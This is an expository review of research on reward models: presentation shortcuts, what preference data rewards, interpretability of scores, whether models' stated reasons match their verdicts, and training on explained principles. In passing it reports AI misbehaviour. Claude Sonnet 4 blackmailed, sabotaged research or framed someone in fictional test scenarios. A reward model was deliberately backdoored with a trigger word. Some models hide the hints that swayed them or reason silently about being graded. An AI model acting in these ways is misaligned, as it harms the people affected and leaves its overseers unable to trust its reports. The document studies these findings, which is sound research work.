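Here μ sets how heavily a reversal counts. During training, each comparison gets a weight of 1 minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1. If the withdrawal warning scores 1.5 points higher than the warm reply, but only 0.9 points higher after one edit removes the warning's headings, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the comparison gets 0.4 of its usual weight.

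Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the HelpSteer3 preference data and tested them on RM-Bench. The benchmark has easy comparisons, where the better answer is presented more attractively, and hard ones, where the worse answer is. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the 4B model was right on 91.3% of the easy comparisons and 41.3% of the hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so on the hard comparisons presentation outweighed whatever the model had learned about quality more often than not. The new weighting raised the 4B model's hard score to 50.0%, which is only the level of guessing, and left its easy score almost unchanged at 91.1%. It raised the 8B model's hard score from 49.8% to 54.4%.

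When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, and kept those weights throughout, the 4B model's hard score fell to 38.5%. The gains came from updating the weights during training. The researchers take this to mean that the reliance on presentation develops during preference training, so measuring it beforehand identifies the wrong comparisons.

In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) had language models write new replies instead of editing existing ones. A language model first listed concepts that might explain a judge's choices, such as clarity or depth of knowledge, and a regression estimated each concept's weight. For the reward model QRM, the researchers took the four concepts with the largest weights in each subject area and told two other models to write with them in mind. QRM preferred these replies to the same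 writer model's ordinary replies 55.1% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 50.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With four random concepts, the figures were 44.1% and 36.0%.

The selected concepts did clearly better than the random ones, so the regression had found something relevant to QRM's scores. But they did only slightly better than giving no instructions, and asking for a concept can change many properties of a reply at once. Calderon and colleagues also say that their method is not causal.

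The rule-based edits and the six behaviours that He and colleagues suspected all concern presentation. They show that scores depend on things that should not matter, which rules out a model that only weighs reasons. But a reward model may well respond to substance too, such as whether a reply is dangerous. Testing this would require changing a decisive fact while keeping the reply's style fixed. Puri and Prakash came closest to this by comparing harmful and sound replies of similar length and caution, and one of their reward models initially never preferred the harmful reply.

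### What the preference data reward

Some of these habits come directly from the labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026; first posted October 2025) looked for the features that annotators' choices reward in seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. For each pair of replies, they used a general-purpose text model from OpenAI to turn each reply into a list of numbers, then subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder rewrote each difference as a sum of about four features out of 32. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

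| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
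| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena is a public website where visitors compare two models' replies and vote for the one they prefer. Its voters penalised refusals heavily, often in favour of toxic content, while the annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset favoured replies that deflected unethical requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory judgements of much the same behaviour. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena comparisons in which voters had favoured harmful content, the resulting model's safety score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance.

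A handful of such features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. A reward model trained from Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.766, so the features recover about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. This applies only to subjective conversations, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

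These features came from the replies alone, and adding the user's request did not improve the text model's predictions. In the medicine example, leaving out the request would be a serious omission. Movva and colleagues suggest that replies usually repeat the important details of a request, which may be why omitting it makes so little difference. But the result also means that, on these datasets, a model can predict many votes without checking whether the reply suits the case.

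Annotators in Community Alignment sometimes wrote down why they chose a reply. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. This is decent evidence that the features are related to why people chose as they did, but it does not establish that the features caused the choices. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not it caused the choices.

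### When a shortcut is a faithful record

Annotators may really have preferred longer replies, so calling length a shortcut can wrongly suggest that the reward model made a mistake. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly human choices favour various traits, with positive scores for traits that people tended to choose. Greater verbosity scored +0.34 on the MultiPref dataset, +0.26 on PRISM and +0.16 on general chatbot-arena data, and conciseness scored below zero on all three. A reward model that favours long replies has therefore learned a real preference of these annotators.

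Length could have come to predict annotators' choices in several ways. Annotators may have chosen longer replies because they contained more useful information, which is a good reason. They may have liked length for its own sake or taken it as a sign of effort, which is a poor reason but still theirs. Or the association may come from how researchers built the dataset, as with the recruitment wave in Community Alignment. Padding a reply without adding information can separate the first possibility from the other two, because a model that tracked only the information would not score the padded reply higher. If the padded reply does score higher, this test can't show whether the model is reproducing a taste that annotators had or one that they never had.

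The study of memorisation does not settle whether reward models rely too much on length either. Suppose annotators choose the longer reply in 65 of every 100 pairs and nothing else about the replies predicts their choice. The best possible predictor gives the longer reply a probability of 0.65 every time. It does well on the 65 pairs where the longer reply won and badly on the other 35, and it can improve on those 35 only by memorising them. Verhoeven and colleagues describe this pattern as overgeneralising. To show that a reward model relies on length too much, one would have to compare the strength of its preference for longer replies with that of the annotators. The cleanest way is to give annotators the same edited pairs as the model and see whether their choices shift as far as its scores do.

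Poor reasons of this kind may be common when annotators cannot check what they read. Calderon and colleagues found, in data mostly from Reddit votes, that clarity, authority and confidence strongly influenced people's preferences, while accuracy and factuality had no weight. When GPT-4o was the judge, accuracy and factuality were among the most important concepts. The researchers suggest that non-experts favour replies that sound expert but are less able to verify them. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to give higher scores to replies that sound expert, and in doing so would correctly predict its annotators' preferences.

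It is harder than it first appears to tell whether a reward model is estimating annotators' votes or relying on shortcuts, because a model can estimate votes using shortcuts, and its estimates will be good if the annotators used the same ones. Whether a developer should mind depends on the annotators' role. If the developer wanted their votes as evidence about which medical advice is safe, their preference for longer answers is an error.

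Correcting the error does not always require new labels. The DynaCF models learned from the same HelpSteer3 labels as the ordinary models but did better where presentation was misleading. The labels must therefore have contained information about quality that ordinary training did not fully use.

### Reading the score inside the network

In an ordinary reward model the last step is simple arithmetic. The network turns the request and reply into a long list of numbers, h, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

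r = w·h + b

Here w is a fixed list of weights, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. The list h is itself a sum. It starts from the text's initial representation, and each layer adds the output of two components: an attention block, which brings in information from other words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The score therefore splits exactly into contributions:

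r = w·(initial representation) + Σ over layers of (w·attention output + w·MLP output) + b

If the last layer adds 1.2 points to the withdrawal warning's score and 0.4 to the warm reply's, it accounts for 0.8 of the 1.5-point difference between the two scores.

Nadaf (*reward-lens*, April 2026) released software for this kind of analysis and tried it on two open reward models, with about 695 pairs of replies for each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has a single list of weights. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 scores 19 qualities separately and combines them with weights that depend on the request, so Nadaf averaged its 19 lists of weights as an approximation.

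Both models have 32 layers. Nadaf applied w to the partial sum after each layer and recorded where the gap between the two replies' scores first reached half its final size. In Skywork this happened about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM the average ranged from 64% for correctness to 78% for safety, and individual pairs varied much more. In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs for each of the three qualities listed.

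A component's contribution to the score is a poor guide to how much replacing that component changes the score, so the large contributions of the last few layers don't show that those layers determine which reply scores higher. Nadaf tested this by running the preferred reply through the network, replacing one component's activity with its activity on the rejected reply, and measuring the change in the score. The rank correlation between the components' contributions and the effects of replacing them, which is 1 when the orders agree and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

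On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf explains that the network's parallel routes can make up for a missing late component, but nothing later can restore what an early layer fails to supply.

Each of these averages covers only three correlations, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and each correlation comes from a single pair of replies. The six correlations run from −0.445 to +0.125. This is too little data to establish that the true relation is negative, but none of the six is strongly positive, as they would need to be for contributions to be a reliable guide.

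The large effects of the early layers are also hard to interpret, because a component can change the score a great deal in this test without representing anything about quality. A change of 30 points is several times the average gap of 6.4 between the two replies in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. The first layer handles basic information about the words, so replacing its activity with activity from another reply may garble the text instead of removing one consideration.

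Nadaf also looked for directions in the network's activity that correspond to concepts, by comparing activity on replies that differed in, say, confidence. Adding any of the six directions tested to Skywork's activity raised its score, most for agreement (1.00 points per unit) and least for hedging (0.71). This intervention is causal, but it is limited evidence about which concepts Skywork rewards. Each effect is about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w, which is roughly what the score formula alone would give. Confidence and hedging are also near opposites, yet both raised the score by similar amounts. When Nadaf tested a few actual replies, Skywork scored the more confident and more sycophantic versions lower. The directions probably share some general quality, such as being a fuller answer, and do not isolate the concepts Nadaf named them after.

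### What sparse-autoencoder features respond to

Sparse autoencoders offer a finer division than layers and components. If the autoencoder rewrites h as a sum of features, each with a direction d and a strength f, the score becomes approximately:

r ≈ Σ f·(w·d) + a constant

One unit of a feature adds w·d to the score. In principle, one could then list the features that raised the score of the withdrawal warning and check whether any of them concerns danger. Nadaf proposed this analysis in April 2026 but had not yet run it.

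*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that computes its score from such features. To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers collected RM-Bench texts that activated it and asked GPT-4o what they had in common. One feature associated with human preference responded to structured, analytical content such as calculations and programming. Another responded to ethical considerations, including privacy, respect and responsible communication.

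The second feature sounds like one that a model weighing reasons would have, but a label based on the texts that activate a feature doesn't establish what the feature responds to. It might respond to replies that protect someone's privacy, to any reply that mentions privacy, even dismissively, or to the tone of text that people tend to approve of. To distinguish these possibilities, one would have to test the feature on replies that respect privacy without using the word, and on replies that use the word while recommending something intrusive.

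*SparseRM* (2025) reports features related to truth. Its reward model uses the activity of Gemma-2-9b-it, an existing chat model. A sparse autoencoder splits that activity into features, and the reward model uses the ones that best separate preferred from rejected answers. For TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the researchers connect four of the top ten features with judging whether a statement is correct. The descriptions of the top features include "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement", but also joking and concluding statements. Negation is common in true answers to questions that presuppose a myth, so a reward model could do well on this test by favouring negation, without assessing whether anything is true. If some of these features do track truth, Gemma had them before the reward model was trained, and preference training would have taught the reward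 model how much weight to give them rather than what they mean.

Neither set of labels shows what would happen to the score if a feature were absent. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this by suppressing features and scoring the replies again. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and had GPT-4o reword the replies, keeping their meaning, until the preference reversed. They also reversed preferences by adding short approving or cautionary remarks to the replies. Because they searched for rewordings that worked, their results show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they would happen by chance.

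Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on four reward models and used the features to distinguish reworded pairs from the originals. On Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a classifier using these features was right 94.6% of the time, while one using the model's raw activity was right 50.9%, hardly better than guessing. The features contain a signal that is hard to read from raw activity. However, GPT-4o wrote all the rewordings, so the classifier may partly have recognised GPT-4o's style.

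Next they suppressed the features whose activity had risen most after rewording. This restored the correct preference in 29.5% of the reversed pairs but also overturned 14.2% of the original pairs, which the model had ranked correctly. Suppressing the most affected features worked much better in a reward model that had been deliberately corrupted in training so that a particular word in the request reversed its preferences. It restored the correct preference in 95.1% of the reversed pairs and left 95.6% of the original pairs correct.

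A deliberately planted shortcut can thus depend on a few features that researchers can find and switch off. The sensitivity to wording that an ordinary reward model learns seems to be spread over many features, some of which the model also needs to score responses correctly. In a Skywork model built from Qwen3-4B, suppressing the features affected by rewording lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. If the features behind correct and incorrect scores overlap this much, a label such as "ethical considerations" may describe only part of what a feature contributes to the score.

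## Whether the reasons a model writes match its verdicts

A developer can read a generative reward model's stated reasons in its written assessment instead of inferring them from features, but those may not be the reasons the model relied on. A model could prefer the careful reply about stopping a medicine because of its length, yet write that it did so because of the withdrawal effects. Researchers have checked whether the written reasons are good and, less often, whether they affected the verdict.

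### Scoring a model's reasons against annotators' reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of annotators' reasons a model can recover. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their choices in writing. GPT-5 split the explanations into single points, such as "Response A omits the product name", an average of 4.4 per comparison.

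Each tested model listed its reasons, most important first, and then gave its verdict. A separate language model matched this list against the human one and scored each human point from 0 (missing or only vaguely stated) to 1 (fully matched). Each reason could count towards only one human point, so a broad remark like "B is more helpful" could not earn credit more than once.

rationale consistency = average, over all comparisons, of (total match score / number of human points)

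If annotators made four points about the medicine replies, and a model fully matched one and half matched another, it would score 1.5/4, or 0.375.

In February 2026 the researchers reported results for 19 models released over the previous year. The best, which included GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the annotators' preferred response about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but scored well below it on rationale consistency.

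In one comparison, a user wanted adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress. Annotators took the limit to mean 100 characters and preferred response B. They noted that A left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and o3-mini chose B. The reasons o3 gave covered three of these four points, including A's excess length, while those o3-mini gave covered none. The o3-mini reasons included B's emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters, but o3-mini did not check the adverts' length.

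Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a model can reach the annotators' verdict while giving different reasons for it. They call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Their study did not test for any such motive.

The measure seems fairly stable. Replacing the model that matched the lists hardly changed the scores, and the models' ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons judged by other annotators (rank correlation of 0.85).

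### Why a two-way choice lets a wrong reason pass

Wang, Wang and colleagues (January 2026), another team at Alibaba, measured how often a correct verdict comes with a poor explanation. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, they compared models' critiques of HelpSteer3 responses with human-written ones. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points were too unlike the human ones, as scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

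| Model | Correct preferences that came with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% |

On a set of mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. If a reward model finds the real difference between the replies in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40, about 20 of the guesses will be right. Its accuracy will be about 80%, but about a quarter of its correct verdicts will have no sound reason behind them. If each question had a thousand possible answers, 40 guesses would almost never produce a correct one.

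Developers usually train generative reward models by rewarding correct verdicts, so training reinforces the text written before a lucky guess as strongly as it reinforces a careful assessment. A shortcut such as favouring the longer reply earns more reward than guessing. In mathematics, developers can limit lucky guesses by dropping multiple-choice questions or rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer, but they cannot do this when the task is to choose between two replies.

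The contrast with mathematics may be somewhat exaggerated, because Gemini checked each mathematical solution against a correct one but checked each critique against what particular annotators had written. A critique that gave a good reason the annotators had missed would therefore count as flawed. Still, this measure agreed with the researchers' own labels on 92% of a small sample of 49 critiques, compared with 73% when they asked Gemini directly whether each critique was correct.

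### Training on annotators' rationales

If rewarding verdicts alone lets poor reasons through, a developer can reward the reasons too. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied two scores:

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the model picks the annotators' preferred response and 0 otherwise. The rationale score depends on how many of the annotators' points the model matches and how early the matching reasons appear in its list. If annotators made four points and the model matched two of them with its first two reasons, its rationale score would be (1/1 + 2/2)/4, or 0.5. If the matching reasons came fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. If no reasons match, the rationale score is 0 even when the verdict is correct.

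They trained Qwen3 models in this way and compared them with models rewarded only for verdicts. The benchmark results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Before this training | Verdict reward only | Verdict × rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
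| Accuracy on JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Rewarding only verdicts made the models' reasons less like the annotators', although these models predicted the preferred response about as well as those trained with the combined reward. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The combined reward almost eliminated such reasons.

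The gain on JudgeBench matters most here because that benchmark compares answers where one is objectively correct, such as solutions to reasoning and coding problems. Learning to give annotators' reasons therefore helped the model judge correctness, not just sound more like an annotator. The effect on the reasons themselves was more limited. On creative writing, the combined reward prevented the decline in rationale consistency but left it only 1.4 percentage points above where it started.

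The researchers also tried rewarding only the rationale, and the model produced verdicts inconsistent with its own reasons. A model can therefore learn to write the right reasons without using them to decide, even though it writes them before the verdict.

Wang, Wang and colleagues used a milder reward, which gives a correct verdict a bonus if the critique resembles the human critique. Few datasets include human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus for the rest. The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques also became more specific, using words like "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

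### What agreement with annotators shows

A model with high rationale consistency can state the reasons annotators stated, but it could still be estimating their votes. In fact, Wang, Liu and colleagues prompted the model during training to predict which response human experts would favour. The reasons it learns to write therefore explain why those experts would vote as they did. Writing them may require the model to count characters or notice a missing warning, so it is likely to represent some of the relevant facts. But if annotators regularly overlooked a danger, the model would learn from the reward to leave it out.

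The list of human points is also a composite, combining three annotators' comments in the researchers' examples. GPT-5 kept only specific faults, removed subjective remarks and dropped statements that conflicted with each other. No single annotator may have held all the reasons on the list, and the procedure hides disagreement about reasons much as a pooled verdict hides disagreement about responses. Annotators who choose the same label can explain it differently, so a second group might have produced a different list. Without knowing how much of the first list that group would recover, we can't say whether 0.4 is a poor score or close to what people would get.

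People's written reasons may not explain their choices either. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people often justify a choice with plausible considerations that had no influence on it. An annotator who liked the careful reply because it looked professional might cite the withdrawal effects when asked why. People sometimes even write reasons that support the opposite verdict. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges decided an appeal and explained their reasoning in a short paragraph. Three of them, probably by mistake, reversed a conviction that their reasoning suggested they meant to uphold.

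Annotators' rationales can still be useful for training, because a rationale written after the verdict can identify a real fault. The JudgeBench results suggest that many do.

### Moral explanations that sound alike

It is also unclear whether the reasons models give for moral choices produced their verdicts. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, about six well-known dilemmas and collected more than 600 responses. In one dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Language models then sorted the responses into the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, the middle ones to social expectations and rules, and the highest to abstract principles.

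In results published in March 2026, 86% of the models' responses fell into the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people's. About half of people's responses are at stage 4, where people appeal to law and social order. The models' average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of several. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher did not change the stage significantly.

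Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each explanation with the stage they thought best fitted the chosen action. The two were usually aligned, but some models often gave explanations based on high principles for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

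The study infers from these observations that preference training and similar methods taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without teaching them to reason that way. It calls this, its main conclusion, "moral ventriloquism". Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and that confirming the idea would require looking inside the models. They also acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to say, and that the models doing the scoring had been through similar training.

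The uniform stage is weaker evidence than they suggest. They argue that a system giving identical outputs to different problems is not reasoning about those problems, but only the stage of the language was identical here. A person who always argued from principles could cite the wife's life in the Heinz case and a patient's right to the truth in another, and be assigned the same stage both times.

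The mismatch between explanation and choice bears more directly on whether the reasons produced the verdict, but identifying a mismatch depends on assigning a stage to an action. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their choices, because a person at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or not stealing it. A choice that looks like stage 4 may therefore be consistent with a principled explanation. Showing a conflict would require finding explanations whose stated principles support the other choice.

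### Whether written reasoning reveals the real cause

A more direct test is to give a model a multiple-choice question with a hint towards one answer, then check whether the model mentions the hint. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention it. An earlier study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

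*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Sycophancy hints, which state what somebody thinks the answer is, are the closest of the six to the result of a vote. When these hints changed the answer, models acknowledged them only 53.9% of the time.

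These percentages depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three classification methods to one set of 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning before the answer and in only about 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the answers are much shorter than the reasoning, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will often miss what influenced it.

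Some influences on a verdict may not appear even in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded but does not always put this into words. If a reward model or assistant silently estimated what its judges would approve of, its written reasons could still mention only the facts of the case.

Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they rewarded only verdicts, though they measured agreement with annotators rather than what caused the answer.

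A model's written reasoning can be informative even when it is incomplete. It may reveal a plan to cheat on a test, for example, while leaving out other influences. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. If a reward model's assessment of a response mentions only the number of headings, there is good reason to distrust the verdict. If the assessment mentions withdrawal effects, that is weaker evidence that the danger of withdrawal determined the verdict.

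One way to check such an assessment is to change the fact it mentions and see whether the verdict changes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* applied this test in November 2026 to explanations of why a request had been denied. It used an exact check to determine whether changing only the facts an explanation named would get the request approved. Three language models also rated the explanations, without access to that check.

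When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the raters gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of explanations. Those ratings barely distinguished explanations that passed the exact check from ones that failed, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67. A true reason can be insufficient to explain the decision, particularly when a request was denied on several grounds.

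Developers may also be able to train models to explain themselves more accurately. In *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), researchers trained a model to explain its behaviour on questions with hints, while also training it on an unrelated task without explanations. The model then explained its behaviour on the unrelated task with high accuracy. This suggests it had learned to report on what it does, since it had no explanations of that task to repeat.

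*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead rewards agreement between a model's stated principles and its responses. Training could change the principles, the responses or both. Agreement also improved for principles and kinds of request that were not in the training data. This makes the stated principles a better guide to what the model will do, but doesn't establish that the model uses them when it responds.

### Training on explained principles

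Annotators' rationales explain particular verdicts. A developer can also give the model general principles in writing and train it to apply them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced such a method for the company's o1 model. Under constitutional AI, by contrast, the model learned only from labels and had to infer the principles from them.

Deliberative alignment starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The developer gives it a request and the relevant safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy before it responds. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and response without it. Finally, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the policy to score its responses.

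OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and that the training carried over well to unfamiliar kinds of safety problems. But o1 differed from those models in other ways, including its general ability to reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the policies.

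Anthropic later tested the value of explanations more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

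To get better examples, the researchers generated responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and transparency, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example, but now it usually discussed why. Misconduct fell to about 3%. When the researchers instead chose training examples using the reward model from their preference training, misconduct was higher than the original 15%. They think the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations.

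Both sets of examples contained the good actions, so the reasoning probably made much of the difference. The added instruction may also have changed other things, such as the tone of the responses or which alternative the assistant chose. The reasoning was part of the visible reply because the researchers had turned off the separate reasoning that the model does before answering.

The clearest evidence that the training carried over to new cases came from conversations in which a user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Training on a small set of these conversations worked as well as training on a set of the artificial scenarios 28 times its size, and it improved behaviour more on a broader test of alignment. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character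 the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%.

A model that had only memorised which actions to avoid in the artificial scenarios would not have improved much from training on giving advice. But the model might have learned what Anthropic would approve of, which would also apply to new situations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Even so, models trained on the constitution described "Claude's" beliefs differently from their own, which suggests they had partly learned the values as facts about a character.

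OpenAI got a much less encouraging result from a related method in March 2026. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, including their reasons for rejecting the alternative. A second model learned from documents about AI systems that misbehaved, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training and no safety training.

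On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic tests of conversation and acting as an agent, training on good behaviour had no consistent advantage over training on bad behaviour. The model trained on misbehaviour did better on one test, which involved difficult trade-offs affecting people's wellbeing. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model.

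The two companies' experiments differed in too many ways to show why their results disagreed. Anthropic's documents described a particular constitution and character, and the training that followed included ordinary conversations and, in some experiments, reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's documents were fictional scenarios from an existing dataset, and the later training concentrated on mathematics, coding and similar problems. The results still show that training a model on documents about good behaviour and the reasons for it isn't always enough to change what the model does.

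*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) trained models to reason about whatever principles appear in the prompt, then tested them on principles they had not seen in training. The trained models followed these new principles better than models that had only received them as instructions, and the method also outperformed constitutional AI. When testers tried to provoke harmful responses, the trained models refused about as often as before, but they cited principles and offered explanations significantly more often.

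## Whether an assistant's judgements follow the case or the majority view

A model's written reasons are an unreliable guide to what decided its verdict, so researchers also test the verdicts. They ask a model for both its own view and the majority view, change the details of a case, or look for cases where most people are wrong. These tests are useful for exposing shortcuts and unstable answers, but less useful for showing whether a stable, sensible answer comes from weighing the facts or from a stored majority view.

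### Asking for both views

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 short statements and whether most people would agree. The statements included plain facts ("A ball is round"), claims from political campaign emails, and aphorisms. The researchers asked each question in a separate chat so that one answer could not influence the other. The models ranged from Flan-T5, released in 2022, to GPT-5, released in August 2025. For comparison, the researchers had answers to the same questions from 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, with about 23 people rating each statement.

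The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time. Most of the differences concerned aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but said that most people would agree. This prediction was narrowly correct, as 12 of the 21 people who rated the statement agreed with it.

A model's own judgements could match its estimates of the majority view 90% of the time without the model deferring to the majority. If asked whether a ball is round and whether most people would say it is, a model that checked the ball's shape would answer yes to both questions. So would a model that only estimated public opinion, or one that formed its own view and assumed that everyone shared it.

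It would help to know how often people's own views match their predictions of the majority view. Nguyen and colleagues scored each person on how often their own view agreed with the majority's and how often they predicted the majority's view correctly. The two scores were close for most people and most models, but close scores don't determine how often the two answers match. Someone who scored 80% on both could have given matching answers to every statement, or different answers to as many as 40% of them if their view and their prediction differed from the majority view on different statements.

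For the claim that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% of people agreed and every respondent thought most others would, so 11% disagreed themselves but expected most people to agree. That is close to the models' average, but one statement cannot establish how often people's own answers differ from the ones they expect of the majority.

The 10% of cases where a model's own answer differed from the one it gave for most people are more informative than the 90% where the two matched. When they differ, the model's own answer can't simply be its estimate of the majority view. However, this doesn't show that it weighed reasons. The 25 statements that most often produced different answers include several political ones, such as "We should support abortion and woman's right to choose", on which 14 of the 35 models gave different answers. A model trained to avoid taking sides in politics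 might decline to agree while still reporting that most people would.

Other differences look like simple mistakes about what most people think. GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability to agreeing that experience is imperative to run a country, but only 40% to the claim that most people would agree. Of the 22 people asked, 19 agreed.

To follow the majority view, a model also has to predict it, and these models did so only moderately well. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person on a measure that combined the two scores. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities reflected how widely people shared and recognised each view. The best models' scores for the statements correlated with people's at 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. The correlation for GPT-4o was 0.13.

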